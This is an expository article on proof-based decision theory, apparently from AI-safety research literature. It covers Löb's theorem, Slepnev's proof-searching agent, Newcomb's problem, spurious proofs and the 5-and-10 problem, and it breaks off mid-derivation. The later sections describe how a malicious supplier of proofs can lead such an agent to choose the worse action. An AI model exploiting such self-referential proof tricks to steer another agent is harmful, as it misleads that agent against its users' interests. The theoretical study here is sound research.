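# Choosing the action with the best provable consequence: proof-based decision theory and Löb's theorem

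## Programs that reason about themselves, and Löb's theorem

Proof-based decision theory combines mathematical logic and decision theory to study how a program should choose an action when it has the complete source code of itself and of the world it runs in. A proof-based agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, outcome u results" and then takes the action with the best proven outcome. Vladimir Slepnev set out an early precise version in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on informal ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later took up the subject.

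Much of what such an agent does follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, explains that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as a fact about the universe.

### The agent and its universe

A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, which its source code already determines. To choose well, the program seems to have to compare that action with the alternatives, but the alternatives will not happen, and supposing that they do contradicts the code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, observe that the question of what would happen if the program acted differently seems ill-defined, yet every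 decision procedure that is part of its own environment faces it. They use the philosophical term "counterpossible" for a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.

Textbook optimisation avoids this problem because the outcome is a function f(a) of the action a, so one can evaluate f at each action and compare the results. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that the kind of agent discussed here has no such function. Its world is a program without parameters, so there is nowhere to substitute a different action, and the code already determines the output, a single number. The agent "controls" that number only in the sense that the agent's computation helps produce it.

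The set-up has two programs. The universe program U() computes the outcome, a number that measures how good things turn out to be. While running, it calls the agent program A(), which returns an action. A() can refer to the source code of both programs. A programmer can paste the source code of U() into A(). Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, lets A() refer to its own source code without circularity. For any program that takes a source text as input, the theorem guarantees that there is another program that does the same thing with its own source text as the input.

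Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, is the usual first example. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if it foresaw two-boxing. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev writes the problem as a program of a few lines. With action 1 for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing, it comes to this:

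```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    clear = 1000
    if A() == 1:                           # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

U() calls A() twice. The first call plays the part of the predictor, who finds out what the agent will do by running it, and the second is the agent's actual choice. Because A() is deterministic and takes no input, both calls return the same value. If that value is 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and U() returns 1,000,000. If it is 2, the opaque box is empty and U() returns 0 + 1,000. The other two payoffs one might imagine, 1,001,000 for fooling the predictor and 0 for disappointing it, cannot occur. So two conditionals follow from the text of U() alone, whatever the code of A() may be:

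- A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000
- A() = 2 → U() = 1,000

An agent can't simply find these two statements and pick the action with the larger number, because other conditionals are also true. In logic, "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. If the agent in fact two-boxes, then "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" is true, but so are "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and Slepnev's example of a silly counterfactual, that Santa Claus appears if the agent one-boxes.

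Requiring conditionals to be provable, not just true, does not by itself rule out the silly ones. Suppose A() is the one-line program `return 2`. Anyone can prove A() ≠ 1 by running it. From this, both A() = 1 → U() = 0 and A() = 1 → U() = 5 follow validly. Someone advising this program on whether to switch to one-boxing could therefore report any value for U() if they relied on whichever proof they found first.

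A proof-based agent is harder to analyze than the program `return 2`, because its action depends on which proofs exist, and which proofs exist depends on its action. Working out what the agent does requires a specific proof system and some facts about what that system can prove about itself.

### Peano arithmetic and the box

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a machine to check. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The system used here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists its axioms, which are a handful about zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, and an induction principle for every formula φ of the language: if φ holds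 of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number.

The language of PA refers only to numbers, but programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a fixed code can assign a number to each. Arithmetic can express every computable relation between these numbers. "A() = 1" therefore abbreviates a long arithmetical sentence about the code number of the program A() and the steps of its run. If the program halts and returns 1, PA proves that sentence by a proof that follows the run step by step.

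Proofs can also be coded as numbers. Checking whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code number m is mechanical, so PA has a formula for that relation. Putting "there is a number n such that" in front of it gives a formula for provability. □P, read "box P", stands for the arithmetical sentence that means "P is provable in PA". Wolfgang Schwarz warns in his lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* that this notation is slightly misleading, because P looks like a part of □P but only P's code number occurs there.

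"PA proves P" is a statement about PA, made from outside it, and means that a proof of P in PA exists. □P is instead a sentence in PA's own language, so PA might or might not prove it, and it can be part of longer sentences such as □P → P.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. In the box notation, PA's consistency is ¬□(0 = 1), "PA does not prove that 0 = 1". Any other contradiction would do as well as 0 = 1, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, which is the earlier fact about false antecedents stated as a rule of proof. A sound theory is always consistent, since a contradiction is not true, but a consistent theory can be unsound, as an example below shows. Mathematicians usually assume that PA is sound, and the results about proof-based agents use that assumption at several points.

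### The theorem and its proof

In 1931 Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability, G ↔ ¬□G, and showed that PA does not prove G if PA is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H, is provable. H's meaning doesn't seem to settle the question, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and both possibilities look coherent.

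In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that H is provable. The four-page paper also contains a more general result that was not in the first draft. In a footnote, Löb credits the anonymous referee with suggesting the general form.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof needs three facts about the box, usually called the provability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated an earlier version of them in a 1939 textbook, and Löb simplified them.

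1. *If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.* An actual proof of P has some code number, and confirming that this number codes a proof of P is a finite calculation, which can be carried out in PA.
2. *PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).* Given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, one gets a proof of Q by writing one after the other and adding Q as the last line.
3. *PA proves □P → □□P.* This is condition 1 turned into a theorem of PA. Verifying it in full takes about a dozen pages of what Schwarz calls "tedious tinkering", and nearly all authors skip them.

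Condition 1 means that if PA proves P, it also proves □P. It does not mean that PA proves the sentence P → □P, which states that if P is true, then P is provable. PA does not prove that sentence for every P.

The proof needs one last tool, the diagonal lemma, which is also used to construct Gödel's sentence and Henkin's. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence S such that PA proves S equivalent to F applied to S's own code number. Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. Applying the lemma to the formula "if the sentence with code number x is provable, then P" gives a sentence S that amounts to "if I am provable, then P". Every sentence in the middle column below is a theorem of PA.

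| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → P) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → P)) | line 2, condition 1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → P) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □P) | line 4, condition 2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | condition 3 |
| 7 | □S → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | the hypothesis |
| 9 | □S → P | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | lines 1 and 9 |
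| 11 | □S | line 10, condition 1 |
| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence P and show only that a proof of S could be turned into a proof of P. Line 8 uses the hypothesis to derive "□S → P" in PA. Since S is equivalent to "□S → P", line 9 gives a proof of S, which was all that was still needed to prove P. The argument doesn't depend on what P is about or use any independent evidence for it.

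Henkin's question is now settled. PA proves H ↔ □H, hence □H → H, hence H.

Löb noticed that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language, which Schwarz illustrates with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then what it states holds, and since its antecedent is also true, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what S states. Therefore S is true, and Santa Claus exists. This is Curry's paradox, and the same argument works for any conclusion. The version with "provable" in place of "true" is harmless because of line 8. The step from "P is true" to P holds for every P, but the step from "P is provable" to P has to be proved for the particular P, and Löb's theorem describes what follows when it has been.

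### What the theorem rules out

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the sentence "0 = 1". Suppose PA proves its own consistency, ¬□(0 = 1). A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so PA also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

This gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. The theory is PA with the added axiom □(0 = 1), which means "PA is inconsistent". If this theory proved a contradiction, PA alone would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. So the enlarged theory is consistent (given that PA is), although the new axiom is false. An agent that relied on a consistent but unsound theory could believe false theorems about which proofs exist and reason from them without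 reaching a contradiction.

Löb's theorem applies to every sentence P, not just 0 = 1. It concerns □P → P, which means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Logicians call this the reflection principle, and anyone who believes that PA is sound believes it for every P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, however, PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P. The case is trivial because a conditional with a provable consequent is itself provable, whatever its antecedent. The result is surprising because the instances of the principle seem to state only that PA is reliable, and one might expect a theory as strong as PA to prove them all.

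PA proves the reflection sentence □P → P when P is "0 = 0", because it proves 0 = 0 anyway. It does not prove the reflection sentence for "0 = 1", although that conditional is obviously true from outside PA, since PA has no proof of 0 = 1. It also does not prove the reflection sentence for "PA is consistent", which is true but unprovable in PA, so P being true is not enough. A mathematician looking on from outside can treat a PA proof of P as good evidence for P, but PA has no general step from □P to P, and it can prove that step for a particular P only if it also proves P.

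For ordinary mathematics this is a limitation. For a program that acts on proofs it can be a source of power, or of trouble, because a programmer can make □P → P provable just by writing the code in a certain way. A very small program shows how:

```
def A():
    for each proof in PA, from the shortest upwards:
        if it proves "A() = 1":
            return 1
```

This program returns 1, although its code might seem equally consistent with a search that never ends. It looks for a proof that it returns 1, and it returns 1 only if it finds one. PA can verify from the source that if a proof of "A() = 1" exists, the search will reach it, and then A() = 1. If P is the sentence "A() = 1", this means that PA proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. A proof therefore exists, and the program finds it after a finite (possibly enormous) number of steps and returns 1. The sentence "A() = 1"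 is a Henkin sentence in the form of a program.

The argument uses no reason to prefer action 1. If the programmer had written 2 in both places, the same argument would have shown that the program takes action 2. An instruction of the form "if I find a proof that I will do this, do it" guarantees that such a proof exists, whether or not the action is sensible. PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. This sentence is the characteristic axiom of provability logic, the modal logic in which □ means "provable in PA".

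### Three theories of rational choice

Decision theorists disagreed about what makes an action best long before anyone wrote an agent as a proof search, and Newcomb's problem is the standard case on which they divide. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports more than fifty years of debate with no consensus in sight.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the best expected outcome, supposing that the player takes it. If the player is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever action they suppose they take, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing.

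According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should take the action that causes the best expected outcome. The contents of the opaque box are settled before the choice, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever that box contains, so two-boxing is the right choice under CDT.

According to updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, an agent should follow the policy, from observations to actions, that looks best before it observes anything. The predictor fills the opaque box if the agent's policy is to one-box and leaves it empty if the policy is to two-box, so UDT favours one-boxing.

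## The search for the action that provably leads to the best outcome

Slepnev's algorithm looks for proofs of what would follow from each action, up to a fixed length, and then acts on the most favourable theorem it has found. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes it in a few sentences, which amount to this program:

```
def A():
    found = []
    for each PA proof of length at most L:
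        if it proves "A() = a → U() = u" for an action a and a number u:
            add (a, u) to found
    if found is empty:
        return a default action
    return the a paired with the highest u in found
```

The programmer picks the constant L. Only finitely many proofs have length L or less, so the loop ends with a finite list of pairs, which has a highest u unless it is empty. The original post did not specify what happens in that case. When a commenter asked, Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

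Slepnev claims credit only for this formalization. According to the history in Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs*, Yudkowsky suggested that a decision can control the world at more points than just the agent's physical location. Wei Dai then described an agent that finds those points itself, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Nesov contributed the idea of an agent that controls a program without parameters. Slepnev's proof search replaces Dai's module with an explicit procedure, at least in simple worlds.

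### Newcomb's problem and a dilemma against a copy

In Newcomb's problem, the two conditionals that follow from the text of U() alone have short proofs, so the list contains (1, 1,000,000) and (2, 1,000). If no other pair on the list has a higher utility than these, A() returns 1 and U() returns 1,000,000.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, U() can simply call A() twice. With 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting:

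```
def U():
    mine = A()
    other = A()
    if mine == 1 and other == 1: return 2
    if mine == 1 and other == 2: return 0
    if mine == 2 and other == 1: return 3
    return 1
```

Both calls return the same value, so the lines that return 0 and 3 never take effect. The agent can prove from the text of U() that A() = 1 → U() = 2 and A() = 2 → U() = 1, so it cooperates. A player who treated the copy's action as fixed would defect. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is always larger.

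Slepnev's agent finishes even when it reasons about an identical agent, though one commenter on the 2010 post worried that two such agents would never finish. It only checks proofs about the text of U(), up to length L, and never runs U(). An agent that ran U() to see the result would never finish, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and so on.

### Why false antecedents do no harm

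In each of these runs, one of the two theorems has a false antecedent. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, so "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000" are both vacuously true. If the search found a proof of the second conditional, the agent would two-box to try to get the five million.

Slepnev explains why the winning theorem cannot be vacuous. If (a, u) is the pair with the highest u, A() returns a. This makes the antecedent of A() = a → U() = u true, so U() really does return u. Suppose (2, 5,000,000) won in Newcomb's problem. A() would return 2, and PA would prove A() = 2 by following the run step by step, and hence U() = 5,000,000. But PA also proves A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 from the text of U(), so it would prove U() = 1,000 as well and be inconsistent.

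The same reasoning works for any U() whose text alone yields a theorem for each action. Suppose that these theorems, which we will call genuine, all have proofs no longer than L. If PA is consistent, the winning number must equal the genuine utility of the action taken, because otherwise PA would prove two different values for U(). The winning number is also at least as high as every other number on the list, including the genuine utilities of the other actions, so the agent takes the best action.

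A commenter on the post argued for the stronger conclusion that PA proves only the two genuine theorems about the two actions in Newcomb's problem. We assume for now that L is large enough for any proof that step 3 requires.

1. Let x be the action that A() returns and y the other one. Let Ux be the highest utility that the search finds for x, and Uy the highest that it finds for y. Since A() takes the action with the highest number, Ux ≥ Uy.
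2. A() = x is true, and PA proves it by following the run. If PA proved two utilities for x, it would prove that U() returns two different numbers. So if PA is consistent, Ux is the only utility it proves for x.
3. Suppose PA proved two utilities for y. Then A() = y would imply a contradiction, so PA would prove A() ≠ y. From that it could prove A() = y → U() = u for every number u, including Ux + 1. The search would find this, and Uy would be greater than Ux, which step 1 rules out.
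4. So PA proves exactly one utility for each action, and these must be the genuine ones, 1,000,000 and 1,000. Since Ux ≥ Uy, x is one-boxing.

In Nesov's words, consequences "appear consistent". The search finds a single outcome for each action, as if each action led to its own possible world, although all but one of these worlds contradict the agent's code.

The length limit weakens step 3 slightly. Two proofs about y might each fit under L while the combined proof, which adds a few lines, does not. A second, false-looking utility for y could then stay on the list, but it would do no harm because the shorter argument about the winning pair does not use step 3. An early commenter similarly doubted that anyone could construct a world in which this algorithm fails to optimise, except by making the world so complicated that the proofs become too long.

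This protection covers only antecedents that the agent can make true by acting. For worlds where proofs are hard to find, another commenter proposed that the agent look for theorems of the form "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is an unproved assumption, and give more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be false. If X is "0 = 1", the agent can prove a theorem of this form for every action and every utility, and no action can expose the bad theorems by making 0 = 1 true.

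### Why the agent cannot run the argument itself

The four steps show that the agent one-boxes. If the agent could find that proof during its search, it could also prove A() ≠ 2, and from that prove that two-boxing yields five million. It can't find the proof because step 2 assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA does not prove its own consistency. This argument therefore doesn't let PA rule out a contradiction among the remaining proofs, which could lead to a theorem that two-boxing yields more and cause A() to return 2. The two genuine theorems are easy to find, but it is much harder to prove that the search will find no better one.

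The agent searches only finitely many proofs, those within the length limit L, so PA can prove A() = 1 by following the whole run. Such a proof must be too long for the agent to use. If a proof of A() = 1 left room for a few more lines under L, the search would extend it to a proof of A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,001, and the agent would two-box. PA would then prove both A() = 1 and A() = 2, so PA would be inconsistent. A commenter on Nesov's post states the general rule that an agent does not take an action if it proves, with enough length to spare, that it will take it. Someone who can check longer proofs, or who assumes that PA is consistent, can easily predict what the agent will do.

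Another program that relies on PA has the same trouble predicting the agent. Slepnev observed that the players are "back to square one" if their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma differ slightly. They no longer maximise the same number, so their programs differ, and each has to prove how the other's action depends on its own. The other player cooperates only if its search finds nothing better, and proving that it won't find anything better again requires assuming consistency. In some games, agents can get around this obstacle by using a different algorithm.

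It is tempting to supply the missing knowledge as an axiom. One commenter rewrote the set-up in pure logic and added an axiom stating that the agent maximises utility: if A() = a → U() = u, and A() = b → U() = v, and u > v, then A() ≠ b. This looks like a harmless description of the agent, but a reply derived a contradiction from it. In Newcomb's problem the derivation goes as follows:

- The two genuine theorems and the axiom give A() ≠ 2, so A() = 1.
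- Since A() = 2 is now false, A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000 is true.
- This conditional and A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 give, by the axiom, A() ≠ 1.

The axiom compares true conditionals, and once the action is settled, every conditional about the other action is true. The program compares only conditionals for which it has found a proof of length L or less. PA can also describe this rule, since it can describe the code of A(), but the description refers to proofs and does not justify the last step of the derivation. The reply recommended keeping the rule that turns arguments into actions out of the theory that produces the arguments.

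### Finding copies without being told where they are

A much simpler method also solves both examples. It replaces every call to A() in U() with a constant, runs the resulting program, and repeats this for each action. This gives the same utilities as the proofs do. A commenter asked what proof search adds to this method when the calls are easy to see, and Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much." He meant the post to show that a program with complete knowledge of itself can still consider what would follow from different actions.

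The two methods come apart when U() contains the agent in an unfamiliar form. Nesov's example changes one line of Newcomb's problem, so that the predictor runs a program B() in place of A():

```
    opaque = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0
```

B() returns the same value as A(), but its code may look entirely different, so substituting constants for A() leaves B() unchanged. If B() returns 1, the substitution gives 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,001,000 for two-boxing. If B() returns 2, the values are 0 and 1,000. Two-boxing yields 1,000 more in both cases, so an agent that relied on substitution would two-box. B() would also return 2, and U() would return 1,000.

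A proof-based agent can do better if PA proves A() = B(). The two original conditionals follow from that equation and the text of U(), so the agent one-boxes without anyone having to mark B() as a copy. Nesov argues that marking where the action appears can even do harm. If U() takes the agent's action as a parameter, a designer may assume that the action matters only there and forget the prediction. Nesov therefore recommends filling in the parameter, treating U() as a constant program, and leaving the agent to work out every dependence by proof. In the extreme case, U() contains two rewritten versions of the agent and no call to A(). Substitution then has nothing to replace, but the agent can still prove how U() depends on its action.

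Soares and Fallenstein count this as a bonus of proof search, since the algorithm needs no separate step to locate the agent in its environment. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, concedes that substitution would evaluate actions correctly in the simple universes studied there, but uses proof search in order to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev notes that the agent can also, in effect, unscramble a rewritten universe program if PA proves it equivalent to U().

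How widely this applies depends on what PA can prove. No general method decides whether two programs return the same value, and the agent cannot use an equivalence that holds but has no proof. With a length limit, the proof of A() = B() and the rest of the argument must together fit under L. U() must also depend only on the action that A() returns. Slepnev acknowledges that a U() that inspects the agent's source code, or counts the steps it takes, could single out any particular agent and penalise it.

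### Keeping the best utility or the first one found

The algorithm so far keeps every theorem it finds and takes the action whose theorem gives the highest utility. Its weak point is the limit L, which Slepnev later called a "magic constant" because nothing in U() determines its value. If L is too small, the agent may not find the genuine theorem for the best action and may settle for a worse one. Without a limit, an agent that waits to collect all the proofs never acts.

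An obvious alternative is to search for each action separately and stop at the first theorem about it:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        search the proofs in order for one of "A() = a → U() = u"
        keep the first u found
    return the a with the highest u kept
```

The 2012 essay *Decision Theories* calls essentially this procedure "naive decision theory". The procedure deduces one utility for each action and picks the action with the largest. If it cannot deduce a utility for some action, it falls back on a standard game-theoretic strategy. Slepnev's 2011 model, which uses a halting oracle, also requires only "some utility value" per action, but adds a safeguard. Benson-Tilsen's version goes through each action's possible utilities in a fixed order, uses a halting oracle to check whether each is provable, and stores the first that is. This works even when there are infinitely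 many possible utilities and there might be no highest provable one.

An agent that keeps only the first utility it finds for each action can be misled by a spurious proof, which is a valid proof about an action that holds only because the agent does not take that action. The four-step argument's conclusion that a consistent theory proves just one utility per action no longer follows, because step 3 fails for this agent. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ y, so that every utility is provable for y. An agent that keeps the best utility would find one for y that beats all its rivals and take y, making PA inconsistent. An agent that keeps the first utility considers only one for y. If that utility is 0, the agent takes x, so A() ≠ y is true and no contradiction arises.

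Step 2 still holds for it. As *Decision Theories* notes, the agent cannot prove a spurious conditional about the action it does take, so it receives exactly the utility it proved for that action. Only its conclusions about the other actions can be wrong. A commenter on the 2010 post illustrated this with a search that finds a utility of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but the argument does not show that action 1 would have brought 5.

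An agent that acts on a single proof is even more vulnerable to spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that accepts any valid proof it is given that some action is best. A malicious supplier of proofs can make this agent choose the worse of two actions.

Suppose the agent goes through the utilities in a fixed order, and the true utility of each action is provable. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent then stores either the true utility of an action or the first number on its list for that action. If it stored some other number, which it reached before the true one, PA would prove two different utilities for the action, and so would prove that the agent does not take it. Every utility would then be provable for that action, so the search would have stopped at the first number instead. For an action that PA proves the agent will not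 take, the agent's estimate is therefore the first number on the list, which depends only on how the programmer ordered it.

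## How Löb's theorem can make the agent choose the worse action

An agent that keeps only the first utility it finds for each action can go wrong if PA proves that it will not take the best one. Löb's theorem can produce exactly such a proof, even when the choice is trivial. The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which one action pays 5, the other pays 10, and the agent can read both payoffs off the universe program:

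```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10
```

Each action is named after its payoff. The problem contains no predictor or copy of the agent, and the two genuine theorems, A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10, have very short proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are still a problem for agents of this kind.

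### How a proof of "I take 5" comes about

Benson-Tilsen derives the failure for the agent that stores, for each action, the first provable utility on that action's list. The agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists. Suppose the agent's list for action 5 begins with 5, and its list for action 10 runs 0, 5, 10. The derivation below omits one trivial line. Every sentence in its middle column is a theorem of PA.

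| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A() = 5 → U() = 5 | text of U() |
| 2 | □(A() = 5 → U() = 5) | line 1, condition 1 |
| 3* | the agent stores 5 for action 5 | line 2, search order |
| 4 | □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10) | A() returns only one value |
| 5 | □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0) | false antecedent |
| 6* | □(A() = 5) → the agent stores 0 for action 10 | line 5, search order |
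| 7 | □(A() = 5) → A() = 5 | lines 3 and 6, since 5 > 0 |
| 8 | A() = 5 | line 7, Löb's theorem |

Lines 4 to 7 show what would happen if PA proved that the agent takes 5. PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take 10, and therefore that taking 10 yields 0. The agent would find this proof, compare 5 with 0 and take 5. PA can therefore prove line 7, an instance of the reflection principle □P → P, because of how the agent's code is written. Löb's theorem removes the assumption, so PA proves that the agent takes 5.

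The agent takes 5. Since a proof of A() = 5 exists, so does a proof of A() = 10 → U() = 0, and the oracle answers yes when the agent asks whether that second proof exists. The agent's beliefs are all true. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true because the agent does not take 10, and the agent receives the 5 it expected from taking 5.

The stars mark the two lines where PA must be able to prove the order in which the agent searches. Under the assumption of line 4, every utility is provable for action 10, including 10 and 1,000,000, so line 6 holds only because the agent tries 0 first. If the list for action 10 began with 10, the agent would store 10 and take that action. Line 3 also depends on the order. If the list for action 5 began with 0, PA would have to prove that A() = 5 → U() = 0 has no proof before it could conclude that the agent stores 5. Under the assumption that A() = 5 is provable,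 this would require PA's consistency, which PA does not prove. Benson-Tilsen concludes that "this particular kind of self-knowledge is dangerous", and proves a general theorem about how the search order determines the action.

With these lists, the same argument fails at the starred lines if 5 and 10 are exchanged. If it worked, PA would prove both A() = 5 and A() = 10 and be inconsistent. Suppose PA proved A() = 10. It would then prove A() ≠ 5, and hence A() = 5 → U() = 0. But the agent tests the value 5 first for action 5, finds that A() = 5 → U() = 5 is provable, and never reaches 0. It would take 10 only if it stored the value 10 for action 10, which requires that A() = 10 → U() = 0 has no proof. PA can't derive that there is no such proof from the assumption that A() = 10 is provable, because an inconsistent theory would prove both A() = 10 and A() = 10 → U() = 0.

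The exchanged argument does work for a different agent, whose list for action 5 begins with 0 and whose list for action 10 begins with 10. PA proves that this agent takes 10. Whether an agent takes the worse action therefore depends on the order of the entries in its lists, which a programmer might have chosen without much thought.

The derivation fails for Slepnev's original agent, which keeps the highest utility it finds for each action, if the agent's limit on proof length is large enough. Even if the agent found a proof that taking 10 yields 0, it would also find a proof that taking 10 yields 10 and keep the higher value, so line 7 would not follow.

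### An agent that always takes 5

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that agents face when they are part of their own environment, state the result without any condition on the search order. If the agent spends enough time searching for proofs, they write, it "will always choose 5". They have a particular agent in mind:

```
def A():
    search for a limited time for proofs of
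        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes 5, although one might expect its search to find no proof with x > y, in which case it would take 10 by default. To see why, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". If P has a proof that the search can reach, the agent returns 5. Then U() returns 5, so the first conditional is true, and the second is true because its antecedent is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be formalized in PA using the source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

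This argument needs no starred lines. Every proof the agent accepts makes it return 5, so it doesn't matter which one it finds first. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making 5 the action that requires a proof and 10 the default.

Their agent is a disguised version of the small program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. An accepted proof must have y below 10, so together with the genuine theorem A() = 10 → U() = 10, it implies A() ≠ 10, and therefore A() = 5. Conversely, a few extra lines turn any proof of A() = 5 into a proof of P. As *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* points out, the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which no longer looks like a comparison of payoffs.

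Several readers of the forum version, *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), asked why the argument favours 5. Demski replied that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code, either explicitly, as here, or through the order in which it searches proofs. Two other commenters worked out why the mirror-image argument for 10 fails. The agent takes 5 if it finds a proof that 5 is better, but it takes 10 only if that search fails, and a proof that 10 is better does not let PA conclude that the search will fail unless PA can also assume its own consistency.

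The phrase "enough time" needs to be made precise, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of P exists but gives no bound on its length, so a search with a limit might stop too early. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a bounded version of the theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2019. Let φ(k) be a sentence about a search with length limit k. Roughly, if PA proves for all large enough k that φ(k) holds whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then for all large enough k such a proof exists. Demski and Garrabrant's agent needs this version, with φ(k) as the sentence P for an agent with limit k. It is less clear how large k must be. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists an open problem about how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion can be than the proof of its hypothesis.

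Demski and Garrabrant argue that it often doesn't help to respond, as many do, that no real machine can be certain of its own action because its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still reason the same way about the case where it does. And although uncertainty makes the alternative action possible, it doesn't make the agent's expectations about that action sensible. If only a damaged circuit could make the agent depart from its usual choice, the agent may expect the departure to go badly because of the damage.

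In the comments on his 2012 post, Slepnev raises a different difficulty for agents that sometimes act at random. If the two runs of the agent in Newcomb's problem use the same random source, the description of the problem already specifies where the agent's copy is. If they use separate sources, a random deviation by the player gives no information about the prediction, and the agent still has to answer the original logical question.

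### A supplier that looks only for a harmful proof

So far the agent has searched for its own proofs. In Slepnev's 2012 construction, one program supplies a proof and another checks it and acts on it. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof of a sentence of the form
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
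        return a
    choose in some other way

def Q():
    for each proof, from the shortest upwards:
        if it proves X: return it
```

A() accepts only proofs that some action a yields u and that not taking a yields at most u. Slepnev first tried to give the agent a proof about what it would do on receiving that same proof, but this fails because the proof would have to contain its own full text plus additional text. The program Q() solves this problem because a proof can mention the short source code of Q() instead of the long proof that Q() returns.

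The sentence X that Q() looks for is:

**X:** A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5.

X seems to be plainly false, because any action other than 1 pays 10. It is nevertheless provable:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q() goes through all proofs in order, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. A() checks the proof. It is valid and has the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so A() returns 1.
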